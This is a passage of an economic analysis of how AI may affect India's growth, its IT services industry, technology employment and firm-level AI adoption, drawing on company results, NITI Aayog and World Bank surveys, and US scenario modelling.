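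Pushkar Maitra and Subha Mani (2017) provide a better measure from a randomised trial of a six-month tailoring course for women in poor neighbourhoods of Delhi. Women who were offered a place were 6 percentage points more likely to be employed six months after the course, and the effect lasted at least another year. Their earnings rose by about 150%, but from a very low base, because few of the women had paid work. So training can work in India, but tailoring is very different from the work of a dismissed accounts clerk. If retraining had the same effect on employment for the ten professionals in the example, fewer than one of them would get a job they wouldn't otherwise have found.

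## Will AI help or hurt India's IT services industry?

India's largest IT services firms are still growing, but barely. AI reduces the labour that software work requires, so clients are asking to pay less. At two of the biggest firms, all of the growth now comes from AI projects, while the older business is shrinking.

Bloomberg Economics expected AI to both help and hurt the industry. In its October report, it argued that AI could move Indian firms into work that clients pay more for, while automation challenges their labour-cost advantage, according to IANS.

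That advantage shrinks as teams get smaller. Suppose an engineer costs a client $150,000 a year in America and $50,000 in India. On a project that needs 100 engineers, hiring in India saves $10 million a year. If AI cuts the team to ten, the saving falls to $1 million, since the AI itself costs about the same in both countries. The client might then prefer to have those ten people nearby.

An $800 million contract between Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services firm, and the Swedish bearing maker SKF is an example of higher-value work. TCS will use AI to redesign SKF's business processes as well as run its computer systems. But in TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026), from July, chief executive K Krithivasan calls the order book's shift towards such deals "very marginal".

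### How big is the industry?

NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026) puts the industry's annual revenue at about $265 billion, a fifth of the global market. Its figure for the industry's contribution to GDP, nearly 7%, seems to be that revenue divided by GDP. This overstates the contribution somewhat, because revenue includes the cost of what firms buy from other businesses.

India's IT services industry works mostly for foreign clients. The industry association Nasscom estimated exports of about $224 billion in the year to March 2025 and a workforce of 5.8 million, a little under 1% of all Indian workers. Almost 60% of exports go to the United States, so American clients pay Indian firms the equivalent of more than 3% of India's GDP.

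### How the firms charge

Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays an hourly or monthly rate for each person on the team. Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays one sum for an agreed job, however many people it takes. Under an outcome-based contract, the client pays for results, such as each insurance claim settled.

When AI saves time, who benefits first depends on the type of contract. With hourly billing, the client immediately pays less because fewer hours are billed. With a fixed price, the supplier keeps the saving until renewal, when the client can ask for a lower price. Krithivasan said that TCS looks for savings at renewal and passes them on, so a fixed price mostly delays the price cut.

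NITI Aayog wants the industry to move from charging for effort to charging for outcomes. TCS uses all three kinds of contract, and reports that payment by transaction or outcome is becoming more common in back-office work such as finance and human resources.

### A contract that needs 30% less labour

Suppose an American bank pays an Indian firm $5 million a year for the work of 100 engineers. Wages cost the firm $3 million and everything else $0.8 million, leaving a profit of $1.2 million. These round numbers are close to those of TCS, which has revenue of about $51,000 a year per employee and an operating margin of 24%.

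AI then lets 70 engineers do the same work, and the wage bill falls by $0.9 million:

| What happens to the saving | Revenue, $ million | Wages, $ million | Profit, $ million | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 100 |
| The supplier keeps it (fixed price, until renewal) | 5.00 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 70 |
| They share it equally | 4.55 | 2.10 | 1.65 | 70 |
| The client gets all of it | 4.10 | 2.10 | 1.20 | 70 |
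| Hourly billing at the old rate | 3.50 | 2.10 | 0.60 | 70 |
| The client gets all of it and orders 22% more work | 5.00 | 2.56 | 1.46 | 85 |
| The client gets all of it and orders 43% more work | 5.86 | 3.00 | 1.71 | 100 |

The last two rows assume that the firm's other costs rise in line with the amount of work. The table leaves out the cost of the AI.

Hourly billing is the worst case for the supplier because the client saves more than the supplier does. Each hour on the bill also covers some of the supplier's overheads and profit, so losing 30% of the hours halves the profit.

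Extra orders can restore revenue long before they restore jobs. If the client spends its whole saving on more work, the supplier's sales return to $5 million and its profit is higher than before, but it still employs 15 fewer engineers. To employ all 100 again, the supplier needs an 18% price cut to bring in 43% more work. That is about 2.4% more work for every 1% off the price, which is a lot to expect from a client that mainly wanted to spend less.

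A saving of 30% is higher than the recent average. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, published in October 2025, cites an analysis by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) of more than 35 pilot projects. In those pilots, AI raised productivity in software development by 10 to 20% overall and by as much as 50 to 60% on simple applications, but by less than 10% in running networks and infrastructure. AI has improved since then, so the averages are probably higher now.

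### How a client's saving can lower India's GDP

If the client were an Indian bank, the IT firm would earn $0.9 million less, but the bank would add $0.9 million more to India's GDP because its costs had fallen. When the client is American, the saving adds to America's GDP instead. India's exports fall by $0.9 million, and its GDP falls by the same amount until the 30 engineers find other work.

Each of them would have to produce $30,000 a year elsewhere to make up the loss, or $50,000 if the contract used hourly billing. Only output above that amount is a gain for the economy, whereas in the earlier example of Indian professionals whom AI displaced, any new work they found was a gain. If the supplier also pays an American company for the AI, India loses a little more. TCS, for instance, has 50,000 licences for Anthropic's Claude models.

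The effect on real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation, is harder to predict. Statisticians might treat the smaller bill as a lower price for the same software. Real GDP then wouldn't change, although India's exports would pay for fewer imports. If the bill shows 30% fewer hours at the old rate, they would probably record less output, and real GDP would fall too.

Krithivasan said that TCS usually passes on productivity gains of around 10 to 15%. If every foreign client got a price cut of that size and ordered no extra work, India would lose $22 billion to $34 billion of exports, or 0.6 to 0.9% of GDP. Spread over five years of contract renewals, the loss would lower annual growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. That would cancel about a third of Bloomberg Economics' lower figure, unless the figure already accounts for it. The loss would be smaller if clients ordered more work, and could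 be larger if AI improved.

### What the companies report

The four big firms grew slowly in the quarter ending 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that revenue rose from the previous quarter by 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, while Wipro's IT services revenue was flat. The first three figures are in constant currency, meaning they exclude the effect of exchange rate changes.

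Results look much better in rupees than in constant currency because the rupee has weakened. TCS's revenue in the June quarter was 13.9% higher than a year earlier in rupees, but only 3.2% higher in constant currency. Its profit rose 4% from the June quarter to the September quarter, to 139 billion rupees, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). A legal settlement had lowered June-quarter profit, and without that settlement profit would have been roughly flat.

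AI revenue at India's IT services companies is growing far faster than their other revenue. TCS's AI revenue reached $3.1 billion a year, just over 10% of sales, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026). It was $2.6 billion three months earlier. Gandharv's *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (2026) reports that AI's share of Infosys's revenue rose from 8.2% to 10.5% in one quarter. HCLTech reported AI revenue of $100 million for the September quarter of 2025, according to Analytics India Magazine.

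These numbers imply that the older business is shrinking. TCS's AI revenue rose by about $125 million between the two quarters, but its total revenue rose by only $18 million, so its other revenue must have fallen by around $107 million, or 1.5%, in three months. The same calculation for Infosys gives a fall of 1.3%.

Part of the change may come from relabeling old work. Each firm defines AI revenue its own way, and one that adds an AI tool to an existing maintenance contract might start counting the contract as AI work. AI projects also bring in less steady income than traditional maintenance. Krithivasan explained that many last only one or two quarters, after which TCS has to win new ones.

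Infosys lowered its revenue growth forecast for the year to March 2027 from 1.5–3% to 1–2%. EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Revenue Growth Forecast to 1%-2% as Pricing Pressure Persists* (2026) attributes the cut to weak volumes and to clients demanding a share of productivity savings.

Krithivasan was more relaxed in July, saying that clients often give TCS additional work when it offers to save them money, so revenue doesn't suffer much. When an analyst cited a prediction that AI could shrink $1 trillion of technology spending by almost $300 billion, he said he saw no such contraction. TCS's flat sales are consistent with his view so far, but investors seem less convinced. By the day of the September results, the company's shares had fallen about 36% since the start of the year.

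AI isn't the only cause of the slow growth. Krithivasan said that clients had postponed projects because of international conflicts, and that airlines, non-essential retailers and carmakers were spending cautiously. NITI Aayog also cites American visa restrictions and tariffs. Banks have spent more freely, and Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) credits their spending and AI revenue with softening the slowdown that quarter.

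### Hiring after the 2025 cuts

In July 2025, TCS announced that it would lay off 12,000 people. People Matters reports that its headcount fell from 613,069 in June to 593,314 in September. The company said it had released only about 6,000 people, while a union pointed to the full drop of 19,755. The two numbers measure different things, since headcount also falls when the company doesn't replace people who resign.

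TCS's workforce has since started growing again. The company added 4,258 employees in the September quarter of 2026, its third quarterly increase in a row, according to Business Today's *TCS adds 4,258 employees in Q2, marks third quarter of headcount addition* (2026). That brought the total to 598,056, still about 15,000 below June 2025. Infosys added 5,043 employees in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *Strong Q3 Performance* (2026).

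TCS let go mostly mid-level and senior staff, and in one recent quarter it hired 14,000 graduates. NITI Aayog predicts the opposite, that AI will mainly replace junior software testers and first-line support staff. Graduates are cheaper, so hiring them may be one way for TCS to cut prices and protect its profit. Krithivasan's own explanation was that TCS hires when clients have work for people or when it can get better talent. He also said AI won't reduce white-collar employment overall.

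### Foreign companies' own centres in India

Many foreign companies employ Indian engineers directly, in in-house offices called global capability centres, instead of paying a firm like TCS. Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov counted more than 1,700 of these centres in the year to March 2024, with about 1.9 million employees.

If the American bank in the example moved its project to its own centre in Hyderabad, the Indian supplier would lose the contract, but the engineers' work would still count as an Indian export. But AI savings would flow abroad even more easily, because such a centre typically charges its parent company its costs plus a margin. With a margin of 15%, cutting the team from 100 to 70 would lower the charge by just over $1 million, and the bank wouldn't have to negotiate.

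But the bank might have plenty of other work for those 30 engineers. About 70% of new centres list AI among their three main hiring needs, according to NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap, and Walmart, Goldman Sachs and Bosch have set up AI teams in India.

IT services firms are trying to earn money from the centres too. TCS launched a business unit in 2026 that helps foreign companies build, run or sell these centres. On 1 October, TCS announced that it would take over the Indian centre of Best Buy, an American electronics retailer. So work can also move from an in-house centre to an outside supplier.

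### Six million jobs or ten million?

NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap, which it wrote with BCG and Nasscom, starts from 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in 2023. This is more than Nasscom's figure for the industry because it includes technology staff in other sectors, such as banks. The roadmap also says technology services employ 13% of India's workforce, but 8 million people are only 1.3% of it, so the 13% is probably a decimal-point error.

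In the bad case, technology employment falls to 6 million by 2031 because AI makes workers more productive, AI-based competitors in the clients' own countries take some of the business, and the world economy is unstable. In the good case, it rises to 10 million as companies find new uses for AI, create new kinds of jobs and open more centres in India. The "up to 4 million new opportunities" cited in the foreword is the gap between the two cases. Compared with 2023, the good case adds 2 to 2.5 million jobs.

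Both results depend mainly on two assumptions. The roadmap expects the industry's revenue to grow by 3 to 9% a year, and the price per full-time worker to rise by 5 to 8% a year as AI lets each person do more and skill levels improve. Employment grows only if revenue grows faster than the price per worker:

- if revenue grows by 3% a year and the price per worker by 6.3%, employment falls from 7.75 million to 6 million in eight years;
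- if revenue grows by 9% and the price per worker by 5.6%, it rises to 10 million.

These growth rates for the price per worker are inferred from the roadmap's results, and both are well within the roadmap's range. Almost all of the difference between the two cases therefore comes from revenue.

The roadmap makes similar projections for customer service, which employed 2 to 2.5 million people in 2023. That number could fall to 1.8 million by 2031 as chatbots and voicebots answer routine questions, or rise to 3.1 million. The higher figure relies partly on software that translates speech or changes an agent's accent as they talk, which would let Indians take calls that now go to workers in or near the client's country.

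NITI Aayog argues that India can reach the good case by teaching AI in schools and universities, retraining current staff and attracting researchers from abroad. More AI specialists would help, since the roadmap puts supply at only half of demand. But a child who starts learning about AI now won't be working by 2031, and India's government has little influence over how much American companies spend on software.

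Revenue growth since 2023 has been much closer to the bad case. NITI Aayog's February 2026 roadmap for technology services puts the industry's recent growth at 4 to 5% a year. TCS is growing at about 3%, and Infosys expects slower growth than in the bad case. TCS's revenue per employee rose by around 6% in the year to June 2026, which also fits the jobs roadmap. If the industry's revenue grew by 4 to 5% a year and its revenue per worker by 6%, technology employment would be about 6.7 to 7.2 million in 2031, a loss of roughly half a million to a million jobs.

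The February roadmap's forecast for the next decade is more optimistic, at 5 to 7% growth a year. Even so, revenue would reach only $500 billion to $580 billion by 2035, about $250 billion to $300 billion short of the government's goal. That goal assumes industry revenue stays at 7 to 8% of GDP. At the forecast growth rate, that share would fall to about 5%, and India would need other industries to provide more of its growth.

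TCS's recent hiring is the best evidence against the bad case. In the September quarter its headcount grew by 0.7%, slightly faster than its revenue, so revenue per employee stopped rising. But TCS can't keep adding people at that rate for long with so little revenue growth unless it pays them less or accepts a lower profit.

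## How fast is India adopting AI, and what holds it back?

Indian firms are adopting AI quickly, but most adopters use it lightly. About 23% of formal firms used some form of AI in spring 2026, compared with 43% in the United States, and very few paid for it. Orlik's forecast of productivity gains in three to five years looks reasonable for the leading firms but optimistic for the rest.

### Why the gains take years

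Orlik told Business Standard that AI won't raise productivity across the economy until firms embed it in their business processes and enterprise systems. For example, a chatbot can draft a reply to a customer who wants a refund, but to issue the refund it needs access to the order and payment records, rules about what it may approve, and someone to deal with its mistakes.

Factories were also slow to benefit from electricity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor. They gained much more once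 each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Fortune (2025) makes the same comparison and also cites the chemical industry, which Germany pioneered but the United States spread through its manufacturing.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe the pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology first spends time and money on redesigning work, training people and organising data. Statisticians mostly don't count the results as investment, so the firm appears less productive. Later these changes increase output, and measured productivity rises above its old level. On a graph, the dip and recovery look like a J.

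Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to connect AI to its order system and retrain their colleagues. For two years only 95 people serve customers, and output is 5% lower. In the third year all 100 are back at their usual work and AI makes them 10% more productive. The firm does not make up for its lost output until the end of that year.

Kristina McElheran and colleagues, in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), found that AI reduced American manufacturers' productivity in the short run, especially at older businesses, while earlier adopters that survived grew faster over time. The AI in these factories predated the chatbot era and probably took more work to install than today's tools.

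Orlik thought India might be well placed because its IT companies have a lot of experience fitting new technology into businesses. But those companies work mostly for foreign clients, who may benefit from their expertise before Indian businesses do.

AI might also spread faster than older technologies. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says it is already spreading faster than electricity and the internet did, according to ProKerala's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). Adoption among Indian firms rose from close to zero in mid-2024 to 23% in less than two years, Free Press Journal reports. Electricity took ten years to reach the same share of American firms, by the OECD economists' count. But an employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, so a fast start is weak evidence of how long the reorganisation will take.

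### How many Indians use AI themselves?

Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimates that 15.7% of people in India used AI in the second half of 2025, up from 14.2% in the first half, according to *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption* (2026). That is about 230 million people if the percentage applies to the whole population of roughly 1.46 billion, or about 155 million if it applies only to working-age people. China, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States all had higher rates.

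A survey of workers found much higher AI use in India. Nation Thailand's *India tops global AI use as adoption surges across workforce* ranks India first in the world, ahead of Spain at 78% and the United States at 64%. If more than 78% of India's 616 million workers used AI, that would be at least 480 million people, over twice the highest number implied by Microsoft's figures. The survey probably reached mainly people who work at computers, who are a small minority in India.

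Personal use of AI doesn't necessarily change how a firm works. An accounts clerk who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email saves a few minutes, but the invoices still go through the same five people. Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy Report 2026* found that employees in Ireland were adopting AI faster than their organisations were redesigning work. The gap may be wider in India, where only about a third of ChatGPT messages relate to work.

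### The World Bank's survey of firms

The best data on Indian firms come from a telephone survey that the research company NielsenIQ conducted for the World Bank (2026) in March and April 2026. The survey reached 1,355 registered businesses with five or more employees, in sectors including manufacturing, construction, trade, transport, hospitality, IT and professional services. The World Bank had chosen these firms by stratified random sampling for a larger survey, and it weighted the answers to represent all registered businesses of that size in those sectors.

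The results appeared in the World Bank's South Asia Economic Update of October 2026, which compares India with the United States:

| Measure | India | United States | India relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using any AI | 23.4% | 42.7% | 55% |
| AI Adoption Index | 0.27 | 0.85 | 32% |
| Firms paying for AI software or subscriptions | 3.5% | 23.1% | 15% |

Basu (2026) explains in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* that the index reflects whether firms buy AI software, use advanced applications and deploy AI in their core business. The index is an average across firms. If firms without AI score zero, the average firm using AI scores about 1.2 in India and 2.0 in the United States. So India has fewer firms using AI, and those firms do less with it.

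Only about 15% of the Indian firms that use AI pay for it, compared with 54% in the United States. Free tools can be very capable, but they rarely connect to a company's stock records or accounts, and Orlik had that kind of use in mind.

The survey covered 1,355 firms, so the margin of error on the 23.4% is at least two percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap with the United States. The survey's coverage matters more because it excludes banks and insurers, which are probably heavy users of AI, as well as farms and informal businesses, which probably aren't.

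These results cast doubt on one of the more optimistic growth forecasts, the OECD economists' preferred estimate for India of 0.4 to 1 percentage points a year. It assumes that 9.3% of Indian firms use AI intensively, about 50% higher than the implied American share of about 6.2%. If India's rate is instead a third to a half of America's, as the World Bank's survey suggests, the forecast should start from around 2 to 3%.

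### What gain does the World Bank expect?

The World Bank expects AI to help South Asia by making workers more productive, opening up export markets and improving public services, but its main messages include no estimate of the gain in GDP. In its companion report on India, it describes the long-term impact on the economy and jobs as uncertain, according to Business Standard's *India among top 10 emerging markets in AI readiness* (2026). Ohnsorge expects India to benefit, but said of the effect, "Whether that's big enough to move macroeconomic numbers, I don't know" (Inshorts' *India to benefit from AI, bring investment*).

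Almost three-quarters of the Indian firms the World Bank surveyed expected faster progress in AI to improve their productivity little or not at all within three years, Free Press Journal reports. Only about 8% expected a gain of at least 20%.

If the 8% gain exactly 20%, the three-quarters gain nothing and the remaining 17% gain between 5% and 10%, the average firm's productivity would rise by roughly 2.5% to 3.3% in three years, or about 0.8% to 1.1% a year. Even if such firms produced half of India's output, a generous assumption, that would add about 0.4 to 0.55 percentage points to annual growth, near the bottom of Bloomberg's range. This calculation counts every firm equally, so the gain would be larger if the firms expecting the most from AI are mostly big companies.

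### Which firms use AI most?

Firms that mainly do office work tend to be ahead in adopting AI. A survey of firms in emerging economies, described by eTrade for all, found that 38% of professional services firms used AI, compared with 3 to 20% in other traditional sectors. Among digital businesses, the share was 73% for companies that sell software online and 54% for financial technology firms. The survey isn't specific to India, but the pattern is what we would expect from the task-based studies.

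The biggest gap in the Indian data is firms with fewer than five paid workers, which the World Bank's survey excludes. Nearly three-quarters of India's factories are that small, according to the IMF report covered in ETV Bharat's *Indian Firms' AI Use Above Global Average, But Skill Gaps A Challenge* (2026). If none of these factories used AI and larger ones used it at the survey's average rate, only about 6% of all Indian factories would use it.

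A study of small and medium-sized businesses by the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII) and the Indian School of Business seems to contradict this. Business Standard's *Two-thirds of MSMEs use AI tools, but only 21% deploy biz software* (2026) reports that 65.8% of the firms surveyed used AI tools, but just 21% had customised software or an enterprise resource planning system, which keeps orders, stock and accounts in one place. Without such a system, AI can write a sales pitch but can't easily check whether the goods are in stock. Most of these firms would have to digitise their records before they could do what Orlik described.

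### Why many surveys report higher adoption

Surveys by companies that sell technology or advice tend to find far more AI in Indian businesses. The business data company Dun & Bradstreet reported that all the organisations it surveyed had AI projects under way (*Indian Firms Boost AI, Only 4% Data Ready*, 2026). The consultancy Deloitte found that nearly 40% of Indian respondents made significant or full use of AI, against 28% across 15 countries (Padmanabhan, *India is racing ahead in AI adoption*, 2026). EY (2025) and CII reported that 47% of enterprises had several uses of generative AI in operation.

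The main problem with surveys of AI adoption in India is who responds to them. EY and CII surveyed only 200 organisations, including start-ups, government bodies, global capability centres and the Indian arms of multinationals, according to Business Standard. A foreign bank's technology centre in Bengaluru is much more likely to use AI than a typical Indian firm. Every respondent to Dun & Bradstreet's survey had an AI project, so its sample almost certainly isn't representative of Indian business.

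Adoption figures also depend on what a survey asks, since an executive can truthfully report an AI project when only three people are testing a chatbot. The software company ServiceNow surveyed 350 senior leaders in India and found that 54% of organisations were deploying AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, but only 11% had moved to autonomous workflows (The Pioneer's *Only 22% Indian firms have AI governance* (2026)).

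Even the less flattering results in these surveys suit their sponsors. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells data services, found that just 4% of firms had data fully ready for AI. ServiceNow, which sells integrated software platforms, found that only 18% had replaced their fragmented older systems.

The IMF says that nearly 60% of Indian firms use some form of AI, well above global averages. That is two and a half times the World Bank's figure for a similar-sounding question. The World Bank's figure deserves more weight because its sampling method is public and designed to represent ordinary firms.

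### Electricity, broadband and computing power

Electricity is less of a problem for AI in India than one might expect. South Asia's grids are now more reliable than the average for developing economies, though still less reliable than those of rich countries, according to the World Bank. The averages are weighted by population, so South Asia's mostly reflects India. Moody's expects data centres to use less than 5% of India's electricity by 2030. It sees delays in connecting transmission lines to the main data-centre clusters as the larger risk, according to IANS's *Data centre boom to add 0.13 pc to India’s GDP* (2026).

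Slow internet connections may hold firms back more. South Asia's broadband is slower than the average for developing economies, and 72% of the Indian firms in the World Bank's survey said better digital infrastructure would encourage them to use more AI, compared with 55% for better tertiary education. However, firms may be more willing to blame infrastructure than their own management.

Computing capacity matters mainly to organisations that build or run their own AI models. They need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculations. In 2026, the government announced plans to add more than 20,000 GPUs to its IndiaAI Compute Portal, which gives developers access to chips, according to the Federation of Indian Petroleum Industry's *Policy & Economic Report May 2026*.

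An ordinary firm can use a model running in another country, so a shortage of chips in India doesn't stop it from adopting AI. The shortage would matter more if foreign governments restricted access, as in the IMF economists' scenario where export controls halve the gain.

### Skills and languages

Only about 25% of Indian companies consider their workforce adequately prepared for AI, down 12 points from 2025, according to IANS's *Nearly 25 pc Indian firms feel workforce ready for AI* (2026). Companies probably discovered skill gaps when they tried to do more with AI, since workers' skills are unlikely to have got that much worse in a year.

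Foreign companies' centres in India probably compete with Indian firms for many of the engineers who could install AI. The centres employed 2.36 million professionals in 2025, up from 1.9 million a year earlier, though Basu points out that not all of them work on AI.

India scores 0.492 on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which includes skills, compared with 0.63 for China and 0.77 for the United States. It ranks 72nd of 174 countries, according to Kapoor and Doda. In the IMF economists' forecasts, that score alone would cut India's gain to 64% of America's. The World Bank still places India among the ten leading emerging markets for AI readiness. The two rankings are compatible because the World Bank compared India only with other emerging markets and credited its large technical workforce.

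Managers and their staff both need new skills. Ravi Bapna of the University of Minnesota told a workshop in Delhi that successful adoption depends on also investing in leadership, skills, governance and organisational change (NCAER (2026)). This is essentially the J-curve argument, and it suggests that training workers in AI won't help much if the company leaves their jobs unchanged.

Language limits who can use AI. A shopkeeper in rural Odisha may need a tool that understands spoken Odia and works on a basic phone. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends low-cost tools like this, which it calls "small AI", over building large general-purpose models.

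India's main public effort is Bhashini, a government platform that translates and transcribes Indian languages. It has run AI models more than four billion times, according to KPMG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Bharat* (2026). That is fewer than three runs per person in India over the platform's lifetime. The count doesn't measure how accurate the translations were or how many helped someone earn more.

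### What small firms can afford

For a very small business, even a cheap AI subscription is a serious expense. A $20-a-month service would cost about 22,000 rupees a year at the exchange rate KPMG used in February 2026. A worker in India's unincorporated businesses produces about 157,000 rupees of value added a year, so the service would have to raise that worker's output by 14% to pay for itself. For a worker with the national average output of 509,000 rupees, a gain of a little over 4% would be enough.

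India's smallest enterprises produce less than 20% as much per worker as its large ones, compared with nearly 45% in the United States. The IMF blames complex compliance requirements, rigid labour rules and product regulations that discourage firms from growing. A firm that stays at four employees for decades has little money for software and few customers to spread the cost over, so reforming these rules could do a lot for AI adoption, even though they have no obvious connection to AI.

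Few Indian firms pay for AI tools, perhaps because free ones are available. But even with a free tool, the owner of a family shop has to find time to learn it, because nobody else is available to do so.

### The pull of American AI

Kumar's article on the Bloomberg report ties the AI estimate most closely to one of these constraints, the pull of American AI investment on global capital. The report also warns about weak infrastructure, which is related because better infrastructure needs capital.

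Orlik explained in his interview that investors can hope for unusually high profits from AI in the United States, or lend to the American government for ten years at around 5%. India has to offer more than that, he said, which is difficult for infrastructure projects. For example, if an Indian power line returns 9% a year in rupees and the rupee loses 3% a year against the dollar, a foreign investor earns a little under 6% in dollars. That is less than one percentage point more than the American bond pays, for much more risk.

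Private AI investment in India rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $4.1 billion in 2025, but the 2025 total was still only about 0.1% of the country's GDP.

The end of the American boom wouldn't necessarily help India, at least at first. Sangeetha G (2026) reports in *India To Grow by 7.1% in FY27* that the World Bank lists stock market corrections that make capital flows volatile among the risks to India's growth. The bank also expects a slowdown in AI investment to hurt South Asia, although less than other developing regions.

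### Data centres add little on their own

Companies have announced more than $250 billion of investment in Indian data centres, or over 6% of annual GDP. Moody's estimated in September 2026 that the direct effect on GDP would be small. During construction, spending on data centres would add nearly 0.10 percentage points to nominal GDP, and the associated power plants would add another 0.03. Once the centres are running, the sector's contribution would settle at around 0.13% of GDP by 2030, or about $5 billion in today's economy.

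Announced investment is usually spread over many years, and some of it never happens. Much of the spending goes on imported chips and servers, which add to another country's GDP. Data centres also need few workers. Moody's puts their share of industry employment at 0.02% once they are fully operational.

Moody's 0.13% is an increase in the level of GDP, so it shouldn't be compared directly with Bloomberg's 0.4 points of extra growth a year. Five years of extra growth at that rate, Bloomberg's lower figure, would make the economy about 2% larger, roughly 15 times what Moody's expects from data centres. Nearly all of that would have to come from people using AI at work, which they could do whether the model runs in a data centre in Mumbai or Singapore.

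Local data centres could still help indirectly. Moody's thinks the longer-term payoff depends on whether they lead to local suppliers, wider use of cloud computing and more digital exports. They would also give India more secure access to computing power. But a country can build many data centres for foreign customers without most of its own firms using more AI.

### What government programmes have delivered

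India has committed $1.1 billion to national AI development, according to KPMG. This is about a quarter of what private investors put into Indian AI in 2025 alone. Bhashini is already widely used, but the 20,000 additional GPUs were still only planned in May 2026.

Indian companies have also released their own models. Sarvam AI, a start-up, has unveiled language models and business applications designed for Indian languages. Open's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that such models aren't yet the default choice for large companies or public services, and argues that India's real advantage is in using AI across a very large economy.

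India's strongest foundations for AI services are its digital identity system, Aadhaar, and its instant payment network, UPI. Both predate the AI boom and already reach much of the population. But Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant at the statistics ministry, told the NCAER workshop that government bodies often define the same thing differently, which makes their data hard to combine. An AI system that advises farmers, for instance, could give bad advice if two departments count irrigated land in different ways.

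Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, thinks India should concentrate on spreading existing AI applications through the economy and invest only selectively in frontier models, according to Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026). The survey evidence supports him. More GPUs would help the few Indian companies that train models, but most firms first need faster internet, usable records and someone who knows how to reorganise the work. The government's main skills programme has a poor record of placing people in jobs, so it isn't yet a reliable source of people with that skill.

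## Could more capable AI make the range out of date?

It could, if AI takes over a large part of office work within a few years. Economists who estimate AI's effect on growth have to assume how much AI can do, and those assumptions quickly go out of date. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which AI makes the US economy 1.6% to 32% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the paper in September. India would probably gain less than the US from the same progress, and could lose part of its service exports.

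### Why the remaining tasks limit growth

Suppose building a house takes 20 hours of office work, on drawings, permits and accounts, and 80 hours of work on site. If AI halves the office time, the total falls from 100 hours to 90, and the same people can build 11% more houses. If AI does the office work instantly, a house still takes 80 hours and output rises by 25%, which is the most that better office AI can add. Even that gain depends on the office staff moving to site work, since otherwise no more houses get built.

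The limit depends on how much of the work AI can do:

| Share of work AI can do | Extra output if AI halves the time | If AI cuts the time by 90% | If the work takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| 40% | 25% | 56% | 67% |
| 60% | 43% | 117% | 150% |

After a point, extending AI to new tasks adds far more than making it faster at the old ones. The OECD economists put India's share of exposed tasks at 20%, so India would reach its limit sooner than richer countries. The true limits are somewhat higher than those in the table, which are based on the assumption that people always need the different kinds of work in the same proportions, because customers buy more of what has become cheaper.

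*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole economy, predicting that AI will have a limited effect while production still needs scarce human thinking, and that growth will probably accelerate once it doesn't. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth therefore differ largely because economists make different assumptions about adoption, research and bottlenecks like this one, as *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes in its review of growth models.

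### Anthropic's scenarios for the United States

Korinek and colleagues model only the United States. They divide workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of employees) and all others, such as electricians and builders. In their model, AI affects only the cognitive occupations, and robots don't improve.

When AI automates a task in the model, the worker who did it may have to look for a job in another occupation. The search takes time, so unemployment rises. The economists ran the model with three sets of assumptions, and they attach no probabilities to them:

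| United States at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Automated share of the work done with AI | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
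| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

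Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year and unemployment would stay at 3.8%.

The 32% gain comes from the extreme scenario, in which AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Workers' total pay in that scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

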